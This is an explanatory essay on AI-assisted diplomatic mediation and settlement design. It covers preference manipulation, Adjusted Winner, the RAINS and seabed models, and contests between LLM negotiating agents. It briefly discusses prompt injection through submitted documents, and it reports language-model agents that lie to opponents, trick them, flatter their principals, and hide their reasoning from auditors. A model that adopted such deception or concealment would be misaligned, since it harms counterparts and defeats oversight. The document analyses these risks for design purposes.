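Forethought suggests that a trusted third party run the tool. This could be the UN or a state that both sides accept, but such bodies often depend on a company's model, and one side may distrust the company's home country. Dialogue Action recommends giving both sides full access to the data behind the tool. It also suggests asking several models the same question and letting the parties examine the answers together. An open model on the mediator's own machines would make that inspection easier and keep the interviews from the company. A tool that holds both sides' secrets needs much stronger protection.

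The tool should also disclose that it is an AI. Bergen and Kraus instructed theirs not to mention this unless someone asked, but a diplomatic delegation that found out later would have good reason to leave the talks.

### How manipulation would show

A party can try to steer the tool in several ways, and each leaves different traces.

The simplest way for a state to manipulate a mediating tool is to exaggerate its preferences. Suppose three states score two drafts from 0 to 10. The first draft gets 6, 6 and 4, and the second gets 5 from everyone, so the first wins by 16 to 15. If the third state claims that its scores are 0 and 10, the second draft wins by 20 to 12. Tessler and colleagues note that adding up strengths of preference encourages exaggeration, which is one reason to use rankings. Under a simple majority vote, the first draft wins by two to one, however strongly the third state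 claims to prefer the second. Where a tool does use scores, a state that gives extreme ones on every issue may be exaggerating.

A party that objects constantly to gain influence is harder to spot. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people with minority views made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their weight in the first drafts matched that share, but it rose to 36 percent after the criticism round. This was probably good for fairness among citizens, but a government that noticed the effect would object to every draft. The mediator can check for this by running the tool again without one party's criticisms and measuring how much the text changes. If one side's objections account for most of the changes in every round, the mediator should ask what that side has conceded.

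A party might also hide instructions in a document it submits, such as a line telling the tool to favour its proposal. The tool should treat submissions as evidence and never as commands, and a second program can search them for text addressed to the software. Forethought suggests openness, so that participants can look for abuse themselves. This works for shared documents but not for private interviews, which only the mediator's staff can check.

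Dialogue Action warns that outsiders could use AI to write thousands of posts that make a position look popular, and a tool that summarizes public opinion for the mediator might count them as real. Many similar messages arriving within a few days would be suspicious, and a small survey of randomly chosen people would show whether the public actually holds that position.

The mediator should also test the tool for bias by swapping the parties' names in an invented dispute and seeing whether the draft changes. Mathen and Sharma recommend independent audits and exercises in which testers try to misuse the system.

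Inconsistency is the best evidence that a delegation is lying about its priorities. Suppose a delegation tells the tool that fishing rights matter most, then turns down a generous offer on fishing and asks for the border road. It may have exaggerated the value of fishing rights so that it could trade them away later. But it may also have new instructions from its capital, so the mediator should ask about the change before accusing it of lying.

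## Tools that design settlements

Once a mediator knows what each side wants, someone still has to find terms that fit. A settlement-design tool does this by calculation. It can run inside a mediation, with figures from every side, or one delegation can use it alone with guesses about the others. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the issues and the possible outcomes for each.
2. Find out how much each side values each outcome.
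3. Search for packages that no change could improve for one side without making them worse for the other. Economists call these packages *Pareto-optimal*.
4. Choose one of them by a rule that both sides accept as fair.

### Three issues, eight packages

Suppose states A and B are negotiating over a border territory, the date B will lift its sanctions on A, and inspections of A's weapons sites. A wants the sanctions lifted at once and as few inspections as possible. B wants to keep the sanctions for two years and inspect every site. Each state divides 100 points among the issues to show how much it wants its own way on each. A gives 50 to territory, 30 to sanctions timing and 20 to inspections. B gives them 20, 30 and 50.

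The obvious compromise is to split everything. Each state takes half the territory, B lifts the sanctions after one year, and inspectors visit half the sites. Each state then gets 50 of its 100 points.

If one side or the other wins each issue outright, there are eight possible packages:

| A gets its way on | A's score | B's score | Package that both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | None |
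| Territory | 50 | 80 | None |
| Sanctions timing | 30 | 70 | Territory |
| Inspections | 20 | 50 | Territory |
| Territory and sanctions timing | 80 | 50 | None |
| Territory and inspections | 70 | 30 | Territory and sanctions timing |
| Sanctions timing and inspections | 50 | 20 | Territory and sanctions timing |
| Everything | 100 | 0 | None |

Half of the packages drop out because both states prefer another one. The search should also include packages that split an issue. A package that gives A the territory, gives B its inspections and ends the sanctions after one year scores 65 for each state, 15 more than splitting everything.

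The fairness rule then picks one of the remaining packages. *Equal gains* picks the package that gives both states the same gain in points over having no deal. The *Nash product*, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the two gains and picks the package with the highest result. If both states would get zero points without a deal, both rules pick the package that gives each state 65 points.

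The rules can lead to different settlements when one side has less to lose from failing to agree. Suppose A already occupies the territory and has adapted to the sanctions, so that failing to agree would leave A with 60 points and B with 10. Maximising the Nash product then gives A the territory and the early end to sanctions, for scores of 80 for A and 50 for B. Equal gains would also give A two sevenths of what it wants on inspections, which raises A's score by about 6 points, to 86, and lowers B's by about 14, to 36.

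The equal-gains rule also assumes that one of A's points is worth as much as one of B's, and nobody can check this. The Nash product avoids the problem, because doubling all of A's figures does not change which package has the highest product. The delegations should agree on a rule before they see the scores, or each will argue for whichever rule favors it.

### Adjusted Winner

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor devised a procedure for two parties, Adjusted Winner, that reaches equal scores without a long search. NYU's *Adjusted Winner* sets out the steps:

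1. Each side divides 100 points among the issues in secret.
2. Each side wins the issues on which it put more points than the other. A tied issue goes to whoever is behind.
3. The side that is ahead hands over issues, or parts of issues, until the scores are equal. It starts with the issue that has the lowest ratio of its own points to the other side's, because this costs it the least for each point the other side gains.

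In the example, A wins the territory and B wins the inspections, for 50 points each. Neither is behind, so the tied issue, sanctions timing, can go to either. If it goes to A, A leads 80 to 50 and must give something up. The ratio is 30/30 = 1 for sanctions timing and 50/20 = 2.5 for territory, so A gives up timing first. Giving up a fraction *p* of it makes the scores equal when 80 − 30*p* = 50 + 30*p*, so *p* is one half. The sanctions end after one year, and each state has 65 points.

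The procedure never splits more than one issue, but that split can be awkward. In an example from NYU, Bob gives three goods 6, 67 and 27 points, while Carol gives them 5, 34 and 61. Bob wins the first two and leads 73 to 61. He hands over the first good, which leaves him ahead 67 to 66, and then has to give Carol about 1 percent of the second. If the second good were an island, a small payment would make more sense than dividing it.

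According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, the procedure's result is Pareto-optimal, gives both sides the same number of points, and leaves neither side preferring the other's share. Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in a paper also titled *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, note that these properties depend on honest reports and that a side that knows the other's priorities can often do better by misstating its own.

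People have used the procedure in real divorces, according to Aziz and colleagues, but in politics they have used it to analyse disputes. Sisk (1999), in *New Approaches to International Negotiation and Mediation*, summarises Brams's proposal for the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Brams showed how the procedure could help the claimants, but that doesn't mean they would agree to use it. The textbook's guarantees are also for disputes between two parties, and the Spratlys have several claimants.

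The method would have other problems in disputes between states. It adds up points issue by issue, but B might accept an early end to sanctions only if the inspections were thorough, so the value of one term would depend on another. It also doesn't account for what each side would get without a deal. If no deal were worth 70 points to A, A would refuse a settlement worth 65. A tool for diplomats should therefore score whole packages and discard any that are worth less to either side than no deal.

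### The seabed model

Adjusted Winner assumes that each side knows what a proposal is worth to it. Governments often don't know this, and computer models have a longer record of helping them work it out.

At the UN talks on the law of the sea, held from 1973 to 1982, governments argued over who could mine metals from the deep ocean floor. India wanted companies to pay a fee for mining rights, and the United States refused. LitCharts' *Law of the Sea Conference*, part of a study guide to the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*, credits a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with helping them agree. The model estimated what a mine would cost and earn, so delegates could see how any proposed fee would affect a company's profits. According to the handbook, India reconsidered when its delegate saw that a large fee, due years before a mine earned anything, would make mining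 almost impossible. The Americans, who had mostly relied on the mining companies for information, learned that companies could afford some fee.

*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) examines four negotiations that used models. Sebenius argues that a model helps when it seems independent and credible, partly because it lets negotiators abandon a position without conceding to an opponent. An Indian delegate could say that the figures had changed his mind, which is easier to defend at home than giving in to the United States. The MIT model came from neither a mining company nor a delegation, but MIT is an American university and the United States was one of the parties.

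The talks produced a sophisticated agreement on payments (Sebenius, *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, 1984), but the United States then rejected the treaty. A 1994 agreement set aside most of the detailed payment terms. Sebenius had warned that a model may be irrelevant where basic values or ideologies clash, and the seabed dispute was partly about whether the ocean floor belonged to all of humanity. The treaty's seabed authority has since gone back to MIT for help with payment terms. *Development of an Economic Model* (MIT Materials Systems Laboratory, 2022) compares payment systems for future mining contracts.

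### The acid rain model

In the 1980s, wind carried sulphur from power stations in one European country to lakes and forests in another, often across the Iron Curtain. Governments agreed in 1985 to each cut their sulphur emissions by 30 percent, and they planned to follow this with a uniform cut of 60 percent. *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) describes how a computer model, RAINS, changed the plan.

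The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria began building the RAINS model in 1983. It combined information on how much each country emitted, what cuts would cost, where the wind carried the pollution, and how much acid each ecosystem could tolerate, known as its *critical load*. The critical load is high where the soil comes from limestone, which neutralises acid, and low on granite. Users could set an environmental target, and the model would find the cheapest set of cuts that met it.

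A simplified case shows why this can beat a uniform cut. Suppose a lake needs 100,000 tonnes less sulphur a year. Country X can cut its emissions for €200 a tonne and country Y for €800, and each tonne does the same harm. If each cuts 50,000 tonnes, X pays €10 million and Y pays €40 million. If X makes the whole cut, the total cost falls from €50 million to €20 million, but X pays twice as much. If Y then paid X €25 million, both would be better off than under equal cuts. The cheapest plan may not be one that every country prefers, and negotiators using RAINS still had to decide who should bear the costs.

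The negotiators took a long time to accept targeted cuts because, as Hordijk and Amann acknowledge, uniform cuts look fair and targeted cuts can distort competition. In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA to analyse several scenarios. In one, only 7 percent of ecosystems would receive more sulphur than they could tolerate, down from 30 percent in 1990. With small changes, this scenario became the basis of a protocol that more than 30 governments signed in Oslo in 1994. Hordijk and Amann estimate that the protocol saved several billion euros a year compared with the uniform plan.

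The negotiators had good reasons to trust the model. Scientific organisations in both East and West funded IIASA, and its researchers came from many countries. They reviewed the input data with each country and made the model and data freely available online. Officials could learn to use the model in a few hours, so a suspicious government could run the calculations itself. IIASA's *The RAINS Model* reports that about 900 copies went to users in more than 50 countries.

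Hordijk and Amann both led work on RAINS, so they are not neutral judges of its influence. Sulphur emissions in Europe fell by more than 60 percent over two decades, but countries were also changing their energy sources, so the protocol can't explain the whole decline. Still, governments used RAINS again for a 1999 protocol covering four pollutants, and its successor, GAINS, for the 2012 revision, according to IIASA's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*.

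### Negotiation engineering

Michael Ambühl, the former Swiss state secretary, turned this way of working into a general method he calls *negotiation engineering*. GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, describes the method in *Science-based Diplomacy* (2024). Negotiators break a dispute into parts, express them mathematically, and use game theory or optimisation to look for a workable answer. The mathematics is a rough guide, so the answer doesn't have to be the best possible one.

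In the dispute between A and B, the slogans might be "sanctions relief first" and "inspections first". An engineer would draw a graph with the share of sites inspected along the bottom and the share of sanctions lifted up the side. Each slogan is an extreme path across the graph, and the delegations can bargain over the paths in between. For example, B could lift a quarter of the sanctions each time inspectors finished another quarter of the sites. Exchanging concessions in steps also reduces the commitment problem, because neither side has to concede much before the other reciprocates.

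GESDA credits negotiation engineering with a crucial role in the land transport agreement between Switzerland and the European Union, and with helping nuclear talks between Iran and six world powers. Its source is Ambühl's own writing, so "crucial" may overstate the method's role. GESDA accepts that negotiators can't or shouldn't quantify some problems, and that the method needs parties with analytical skill who are open to a rational approach. A delegation without that skill would have good reason to suspect that the other side had chosen the variables to suit itself.

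Samarasan (1990) argues in *Negotiation as Discovery and Design* that parties to a dispute can use models productively only if they all accept their use, understand them at some level, and feel that the process is partly theirs. Otherwise each side may bring its own model and attack the other's, which some writers call "the battle of the printout".

Samarasan also criticises the usual division of labour, in which technical experts agree on a model while the people with authority stay away. Experts have national interests too, and negotiators who did not help to build a model can easily ignore its results. He suggests a simple version of the model that negotiators can change, linked to a detailed one for testing their ideas. A team building a settlement-design tool today could copy that arrangement.

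### Where people lose track

People need this kind of help in negotiations with as few as five issues. In *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), 32 people acted as tenants and negotiated a lease with GPT-4 as the landlord. They bargained over one, three, five or seven issues, each with seven options, and could earn a bonus for good results. Without help, their share of the available points held steady up to three issues, then dropped sharply at five and again at seven.

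Meeting in the middle often gave the two sides a lower combined score. On the question of which utilities the rent should cover, the middle option was worth 55 points to the tenant and 65 to the landlord, for a total of 120. Covering all utilities and cleaning was worth 100 to the tenant and 35 to the landlord, for a total of 135. Neither side could work out which option had the higher total from its own scores alone.

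Each person then repeated the exercise with a visual aid, a grid with one row for each issue and one square for each option. The aid first treated all seven options as equally acceptable to the landlord. After each offer, it gave the most weight to the option the landlord had proposed, less to its neighbours, and very little to the rest. Without some smaller adjustments, one offer would raise the proposed option's weight from about 14 to 40 percent and each neighbour's to 20 percent. A square turned bright green if its option seemed acceptable to the landlord and was good for the tenant.

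With the aid, the tenants' results no longer fell significantly as issues were added, and the joint score rose. Deals on seven issues were 12.4 points closer to the Pareto-optimal ones than without the aid, but with one issue the difference was only 0.09. However, everyone did the unaided negotiations first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. All the issues also counted equally and allowed gains for both sides, which made the negotiations much easier than those at a peace conference.

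A delegation could use such an aid without the other side's cooperation, since it needs only the user's own priorities and the offers made so far. But it would have trouble with a stubborn opponent, because it treats repeated similar offers as a sign that the other side won't accept other options. A landlord who kept repeating one extreme demand could make a reasonable compromise look unachievable.

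### What language models add

The older methods need numbers, but ministers rarely think in points. A language model can get the numbers from an ordinary conversation. Suppose B's minister says that full inspections matter as much as the territory and the sanctions timing combined, and that the timing matters one and a half times as much as the territory. The only division of 100 points that fits both statements is 20 for territory, 30 for timing and 50 for inspections. The tool should show the minister these figures and a trade they imply, and ask whether the trade sounds right.

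A model can also draft the clauses, which often raises new issues. For example, "Sanctions end after one year" could mean one year from signature, from ratification or from the first inspection. If the start date matters to either side, the package needs a new score. Forethought's sketch of automated arbitration includes a useful check, in which the system extracts a contract's key terms and the parties confirm its interpretation before going further.

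In the search for a settlement, it makes sense to use the language model to suggest terms that nobody has listed, such as a joint customs post that might suit both sides better than any line on the map. An ordinary program is better suited to scoring the packages, because it can handle millions of them and gives the same answer every time.

Forethought's automated negotiation would hand the bargaining to AI delegates. Each delegate would read the background documents and ask its principal about the points it was least sure of. It would then bargain through a neutral mediator and go back to its principal with any important question it couldn't confidently decide. In higher-stakes negotiations, the parties might rely on open code and cryptographic security instead of trusting a third party to run the mediator.

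Setting the threshold for when a delegate must consult its principal is a political decision. A delegate that consults the minister too often saves the minister little work, but one that consults too rarely could trade away access to a weapons site that the minister would never have given up. Forethought also regards getting a delegate to serve its principal's real interests, instead of flattering the principal, as an unsolved problem. A flattering delegate might return with a proposal that pleased the minister but that parliament would reject.

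In Forethought's basic sketch, each delegate represents one principal, but governments contain ministries that disagree. Forethought also mentions delegates that represent groups and delegates that exist for only one task. A government could give its defence and trade ministries a delegate each, have the two delegates agree on a joint position before the talks, and delete both afterwards to protect the secrets they held.

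### Testing the rules before anyone signs

A package can score well and still fail because someone exploits its rules. Forethought's *charter tech* is meant to catch this. The software would read a draft treaty or constitution and model who holds power and what each actor wants and knows. It would then forecast how the actors would behave under the draft, look for ways to abuse its rules, and suggest safer wording that keeps the drafters' intent.

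Suppose the deal between A and B ends sanctions after one year unless a joint commission finds that A has broken the terms. A has a seat on the commission, which decides by consensus, so A can block any finding against itself and the sanctions will end even if it breaks the terms. If the drafters reverse the rule, so that sanctions end only once the commission confirms that A has complied, B can block the confirmation and keep the sanctions forever. A commission with one member from each side and a neutral chair, deciding by majority, would remove both vetoes. The two governments would then dispute who appoints the chair, so the tool should also examine the rule for that appointment.

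Charter tech is still a design. Forethought proposes testing it with groups that change their rules often, such as open-source software projects, so that developers can compare its forecasts with what people do. It also suggests collecting past failures of governance and running simulations with some participants who try to cheat. The tool's analysis would also help someone exploit a treaty, so Forethought thinks access should be wide. In talks between two states, this means both should see the list of loopholes before signing.

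### Deals that no procedure can guarantee

Even a perfect search can miss deals when each side's valuation is secret. In 1983, economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a theorem about this that applies to both human mediators and software. It is probably one of the impossibility theorems behind Forethought's warning that parties will sometimes benefit from lying to a neutral mediator.

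Suppose one state might sell another a disused naval base. Each knows what the base is worth to itself but not to the other, and each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Ideally, they would trade whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can guarantee this if both sides are free to walk away, no outsider adds money, and each side reports whatever serves it best.

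In this example, the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's. Simple rules can achieve this. Each side submits a sealed price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Each side has an incentive to shade its price, the buyer downward and the seller upward. If the other does the same, a buyer with value *v* does best to offer 2*v*/3 + 1/12, and a seller with value *c* does best to ask for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, while a seller with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52. The sale fails, although it would have produced a joint gain of 0.2.

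If *x* is the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's, then *x* has a probability density of 1 − *x*. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain would be the integral of *x*(1 − *x*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The best procedure completes only the sales where *x* is at least 1/4, which reduces the average gain to 9/64. It therefore captures 9/64 ÷ 1/6 = 27/32 of the possible gain, or about 84 percent. The loss is this small, even though the procedure misses 44 percent of the worthwhile sales, because the missed sales are the ones with the least to gain.

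If the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or rejects it, they capture 75 percent on average. A neutral system could raise that by only about nine percentage points in this example.

The theorem applies only when the two sides can't be sure that a deal exists. If everyone knew that the base was worth less than 0.4 to the seller and more than 0.6 to the buyer, they could always trade at a fixed price of 0.5. The first territorial dispute between A and B is similar. If both accept that A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, a 60–40 split is better than war for both, whatever their secret costs of fighting. A might still gamble on a bigger demand, as in Fey and Ramsay's example, but a mediator could propose a split that both would prefer to war without asking either side to reveal its costs. The hard part would be agreeing on the odds, and a shared model like the ones for the seabed and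 acid rain might help more with that than a better bargaining procedure.

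## Making a tool enlarge the joint gain instead of one side's share

A settlement-design tool can find good trades only if it has each side's real priorities, which are also what an opponent would most like to know. Negotiation researchers call raising the joint gain *creating value* and taking a bigger share of it *claiming value*. In the 1980s, David Lax and James Sebenius named the tension between the two the *negotiator's dilemma*. A delegation that reveals its priorities makes trades easier to find, but the other side may then take most of the benefit. Hiding them reduces that risk but may mean missing the trade altogether.

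### What a lie buys

In the three-issue example, A put 50 points on territory, 30 on the timing of sanctions relief and 20 on inspections, while B put 20, 30 and 50. With honest reports, Adjusted Winner gave each state 65 points. Now suppose A has learned B's figures, perhaps from a leak, and reports 21, 31 and 48 instead of its true figures.

A now outbids B by one point each on territory and timing, so it wins both. B wins inspections by 50 to 48. By the reported points, A leads 52 to 50 and has to give some of its gains back to B. It starts with timing, where the ratio of A's points to B's is 31/30, lower than the 21/20 on territory. If A gives back a share *p* of timing, the scores are equal when 52 − 31*p* = 50 + 30*p*, which makes *p* about 0.03. B therefore keeps its sanctions for about 24 days of the two years it wanted.

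By their stated priorities, both states then have 51 points, so the result looks fair. But by A's real priorities, A has 79 points and B has 51. The total is still 130, so the only effect of A's knowledge was to transfer 14 points from B to A.

B may lie too. If it expects A to be honest, its matching lie is 48, 31 and 21. When both lie, B wins the territory and A wins the inspections, so each gets the one it values less, and they split the timing. Each ends up with 35 real points, fewer than the 50 it would get from splitting everything. The loss doesn't show in the reported figures, which give each state 63.5 points.

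Lying is also risky without good information. Suppose B's priorities are really 23, 32 and 45, but A is working from the old figures and again reports 21, 31 and 48. B now wins both the territory and the timing, and A finishes with about 23 points instead of the 63 it would have had by reporting truthfully. A side that has to guess the other's figures has a good reason to report its own truthfully.

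### The envoy's question

On 27 November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's special envoy for investment and economic cooperation, told journalists that AI helps people prepare for international talks. According to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's report *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), he said users can load data into a model, ask what an agreement would look like, and then ask how to make it reflect Russia's position more fully and with better arguments. He added that people must always check the output.

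According to that account, Dmitriev spoke about agreements in general. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, in *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (2026), connects his remarks to a peace deal with Ukraine and notes that he did not name the models he uses.

Most delegations would probably ask a tool how a draft could better reflect their position, and whether the answer creates value or only claims it depends on the draft. Suppose A asks this about the 65–65 package. A competent tool would suggest lifting the sanctions at once, which changes the scores to 80 for A and 50 for B, so A's 15-point gain comes entirely from B. If the draft instead splits every issue down the middle, giving each side 50 points, the same question could lead to the same 80–50 package. A would then gain 30 points without B losing any. A's minister can't tell these cases apart unless the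 tool also estimates how each change affects B.

### What negotiation contests found

In February 2025, researchers at MIT held a contest for AI negotiators, inspired by Robert Axelrod's tournaments of programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, report that 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for 451 agents, which negotiated with each other 180,098 times. The final round had three scenarios. In one, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In the other two, they negotiated a rental contract and a job contract, where trades across issues could raise the two sides' combined gain.

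A language model rated each agent's instructions for warmth and for dominance. Warm agents created more value and earned more for themselves because they reached deals more often. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents, and their lead in creating value was no longer significant. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they deadlocked more often. Nobody assigned warmth at random, so the people who wrote warm instructions may also have been better at writing instructions generally.

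One of the agents that claimed the most value tricked its opponents into revealing their bargaining positions. Those opponents were among the least satisfied in the contest, which lowered the agent's overall rank because satisfaction was also scored. The agent that earned the most points in the multi-issue scenarios was in the 99th percentile for creating value, and its counterparts were the second most satisfied. Its instructions were to analyse both sides' priorities at length before making offers, and to keep that analysis hidden. So an agent that works for one side and hides its analysis can still create a lot of value.

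Those were single encounters between strangers with nothing at stake. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes a caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the researchers. Warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly. Small states dealing with large ones are often in that position.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) separated creating joint gain from claiming a share of it more clearly, using business-school exercises for which the best possible joint gain could be calculated. In a job negotiation with several issues, 23 pairs of students reached 87 percent of that maximum on average. Pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 96 percent and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents 80 percent. When GPT-5 bargained against students over the price of a property, it took 60.3 percent of the joint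 gain. In a hiring negotiation with several issues, it took 46.2 percent, not significantly different from half. The students had just had coaching on multi-issue bargaining, so the two results aren't quite comparable.

Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23 to 50 percent. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check, and negotiators have little else to argue with when they discuss only price. This is a reason to add issues to a negotiation even before anyone looks for trades.

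Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine language models bargain over supply contracts 9,840 times. The agents agreed in 98.9 percent of cases and achieved 95.4 percent of the best possible joint gain, before accounting for delay. But they took about three rounds, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. The delay reduced the joint gain by between 21 and 34 percent of the best possible gain, depending on how patient the parties were.

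Each side's share depended more on which company had made its model than on how capable the model was. A government using an AI delegate would not want its share of a treaty's gains to depend on its supplier. In 19.2 percent of negotiations, the weakest models also accepted contracts worse for them than no deal, compared with at most 0.6 percent for the stronger models. An ordinary program should therefore check every offer against the reservation point before a delegate can accept it.

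### Choosing what to reward

A builder's most basic choice is what to train the system for. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by trial and error to act as a buyer. When a deal was possible, the reward for reaching one was (*B* − *P*)/(*B* − *C*), where *B* is the buyer's budget, *C* the seller's cost and *P* the agreed price. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, a price of $35 earns 0.75 and a price of $45 earns 0.25. Failing to reach a deal earns 0. The joint gain is $20 at either price, so once the buyer can close a deal, it can increase its reward only by taking a larger share of that gain.

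The model first learned to make very low opening offers, which soon led to deadlocks. It then became more persuasive and got its low prices without losing the deals. By the end, this mid-sized model claimed more than models over ten times its size.

A builder could favour joint gain by rewarding the system for the sum of both sides' points. In the three-issue example, the system would learn to give A the territory and B the inspections. It would learn nothing about sanctions timing, because every way of dividing that issue leaves the total at 130. If the reward also included the worse-off side's gain, the system would learn to set the timing at one year, which gives each side 65 points.

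A reward for joint gain can also teach a system to seek agreement too often. Hale and Gratch paid their human mediators a bonus of $1.50 to $3.00, depending on how much of the possible joint gain the deal achieved, and no bonus if a disputant walked away. A tool trained on that bonus would learn to press for a deal even when one side should leave. Liu and colleagues' reward handles this better because a purchase above the buyer's budget scores below zero.

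Rewarding a system for joint gain during training does not control how people use it later. A delegation can still ask it Dmitriev's question, or retrain an open model to maximise the delegation's own share. Training may also fail to carry over to new conditions. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026), agents for shippers and carriers bargained over freight prices, and a matching procedure then decided which of the agreed deals went ahead. One carrier agent had trained only on isolated negotiations. When shippers were scarce and it had to compete for them, the share of rounds in which it found a partner fell from 62 to 16 percent. A tool trained on disputes between two states could do just as badly when several states are competing for the same ally.

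The freight contest also included nine language models of up to 72 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading systems. They lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest specialised programs and won none. Price was the only issue, so the contest tested claiming. It provides little evidence about how well language models find trades, which is where they would be most useful to diplomats.

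### One tool, shown to everyone

If each side brings its own AI agent, the side with the better agent may simply get a larger share. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that in retail price negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 percent more than when the agents were equally capable. A tool shared by all sides removes that difference. But each delegation can still use a private AI system to work out which lies to the shared tool would benefit it most, and whoever runs the shared tool could bias it toward one side.

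Showing every proposal to all sides at once makes it harder for one side to tilt the outcome by withholding options. Suppose state A uses the tool alone and finds three Pareto-optimal packages. The first is worth 80 to A and 50 to state B, the second is worth 65 to each, and the third is worth 50 to A and 80 to B. A could show B only the first and truthfully call it efficient. If both states see all three at the same time, B can argue for one of the others.

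But each side should see only its own scores. Suppose the tool tells A that a package giving A the territory and B everything else is worth 80 points to B. A can subtract that from 100 to learn that B put 20 points on territory. One more score of this kind would show A how B divided the rest of its points, and A could then tell the lie that earned A 79 points.

### How much to learn about the other side

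Negotiators find trades by estimating each other's priorities. Stopping tools from making these estimates could prevent lies like A's, which required knowing B's priorities, but it could also make trades harder to find. Zhu and colleagues gave their models one module that tracked what the other side seemed to want and another that planned each round. With these modules, pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents rose from 80 to 90 percent of the best possible joint gain, and no model did significantly worse than the students any longer. GPT-5 hardly changed, probably because it was already near the maximum.

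Forbidding estimates of the other side's reservation point while allowing estimates of its priorities isn't enough. Reservation points are more useful for extracting concessions, but A's lie in the three-issue example used only priorities. A better rule would control who receives the information. A shared tool can hold both sides' figures, use them to search for agreements, and never pass them on. A could still build its own model of B from speeches and old treaties, but if that model is a few points off, A could end up with 23 points instead of 63.

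### A single text

Usually, each side proposes its own draft and then defends it. With a *single negotiating text*, both sides instead work on one neutral draft through rounds of criticism and revision, as in Forethought's fast facilitation. Each side then accepts or rejects the result. *Getting to Yes* describes how American mediators used this method with Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978, going through about 23 drafts in 13 days. Software could produce that many drafts in an afternoon, but the delegations would still need time to consult their governments.

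The method makes extreme opening offers, the first trick Liu and colleagues' buyer learned, much less effective. As in the seabed model, a government also doesn't have to concede openly to its rival. Later drafts tend to stay close to the first, so the tool could write two or three quite different first drafts and let the sides choose which to work on. A side can also refuse the final text in the hope of one more revision, so everyone should know beforehand how many rounds there will be.

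### Improving a deal that both sides have signed

In 1985 Howard Raiffa proposed the *post-settlement settlement*. The sides first reach a deal on their own. A third party then learns their priorities in confidence and looks for a deal that both would prefer. If either side refuses the new deal, the old one stands. A settlement-design tool could act as the third party.

Suppose A and B have signed the deal that splits everything, worth 50 points each. If they now report their priorities honestly, the tool can offer them 65 each. If both lie, the tool proposes the package that is actually worth 35 to each, and both refuse it and keep their 50. The signed deal limits the damage from lying, which makes this better than running the same procedure with nothing signed.

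The method does not stop one side from exploiting the other. If only A lies, the tool proposes the package worth 79 to A and 51 to B. B is one point better off than under the signed deal, so it may well accept without knowing it could have had 65. Sides that expect a second stage may also bargain harder in the first, because the signed deal becomes the least they can get. And a government that has just won a difficult vote on a treaty won't be eager to reopen it. The method therefore seems best suited to details that governments settle after the main agreement, such as inspection schedules and the order of payments.

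### Logs and audits

The operator can publish the tool's code and objective before the talks and keep a complete log of inputs and proposals. Auditors chosen by both sides can then rerun the calculation and see whether they get the same packages. This would expose an operator who had tampered with the results.

Auditors would find it much harder to catch a dishonest delegation, because 21, 31 and 48 is a valid set of priorities. Inconsistent behaviour later might suggest a lie, as it would to a mediator, but it wouldn't prove one. Full publication would expose the honest side's figures to everyone it negotiates with next, so the inputs should stay with the auditors for years.

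AI delegates make auditing harder still. Liu and colleagues' AI buyer reasons in a private scratchpad that the seller never sees, and the most successful multi-issue agent in the MIT contest hid its analysis, as instructed. A log of the messages would not include this private reasoning, so an auditor would need access to it too, and governments will be very reluctant to hand it over.

### What a builder should report

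The Cooperative AI Foundation wants applicants to define a beneficial outcome, and "both sides gained" is too weak a definition. The table compares four outcomes of the three-issue example, assuming that failing to reach a deal is worth zero to each state.

| Outcome | A's and B's points | Joint gain | Worse-off side's gain | Share of best possible joint gain | What A could add at no cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
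| Both honest | 65, 65 | 130 | 65 | 100% | 0 |
| Only A lies | 79, 51 | 130 | 51 | 100% | 0 |
| Everything split | 50, 50 | 100 | 50 | 77% | 30 |
| Both lie | 35, 35 | 70 | 35 | 54% | 51 |

If a builder reported only the joint gain, a deal that A won by lying would get a full score. The worse-off side's gain shows the difference between that deal and an honest one. Zhu and colleagues measure the share of the best possible joint gain that a deal achieves, which allows easy disputes to be compared with hard ones. But this measure adds A's points to B's as if they were worth the same. The measure in the last column avoids this by holding B's score fixed and calculating how much better A could do.

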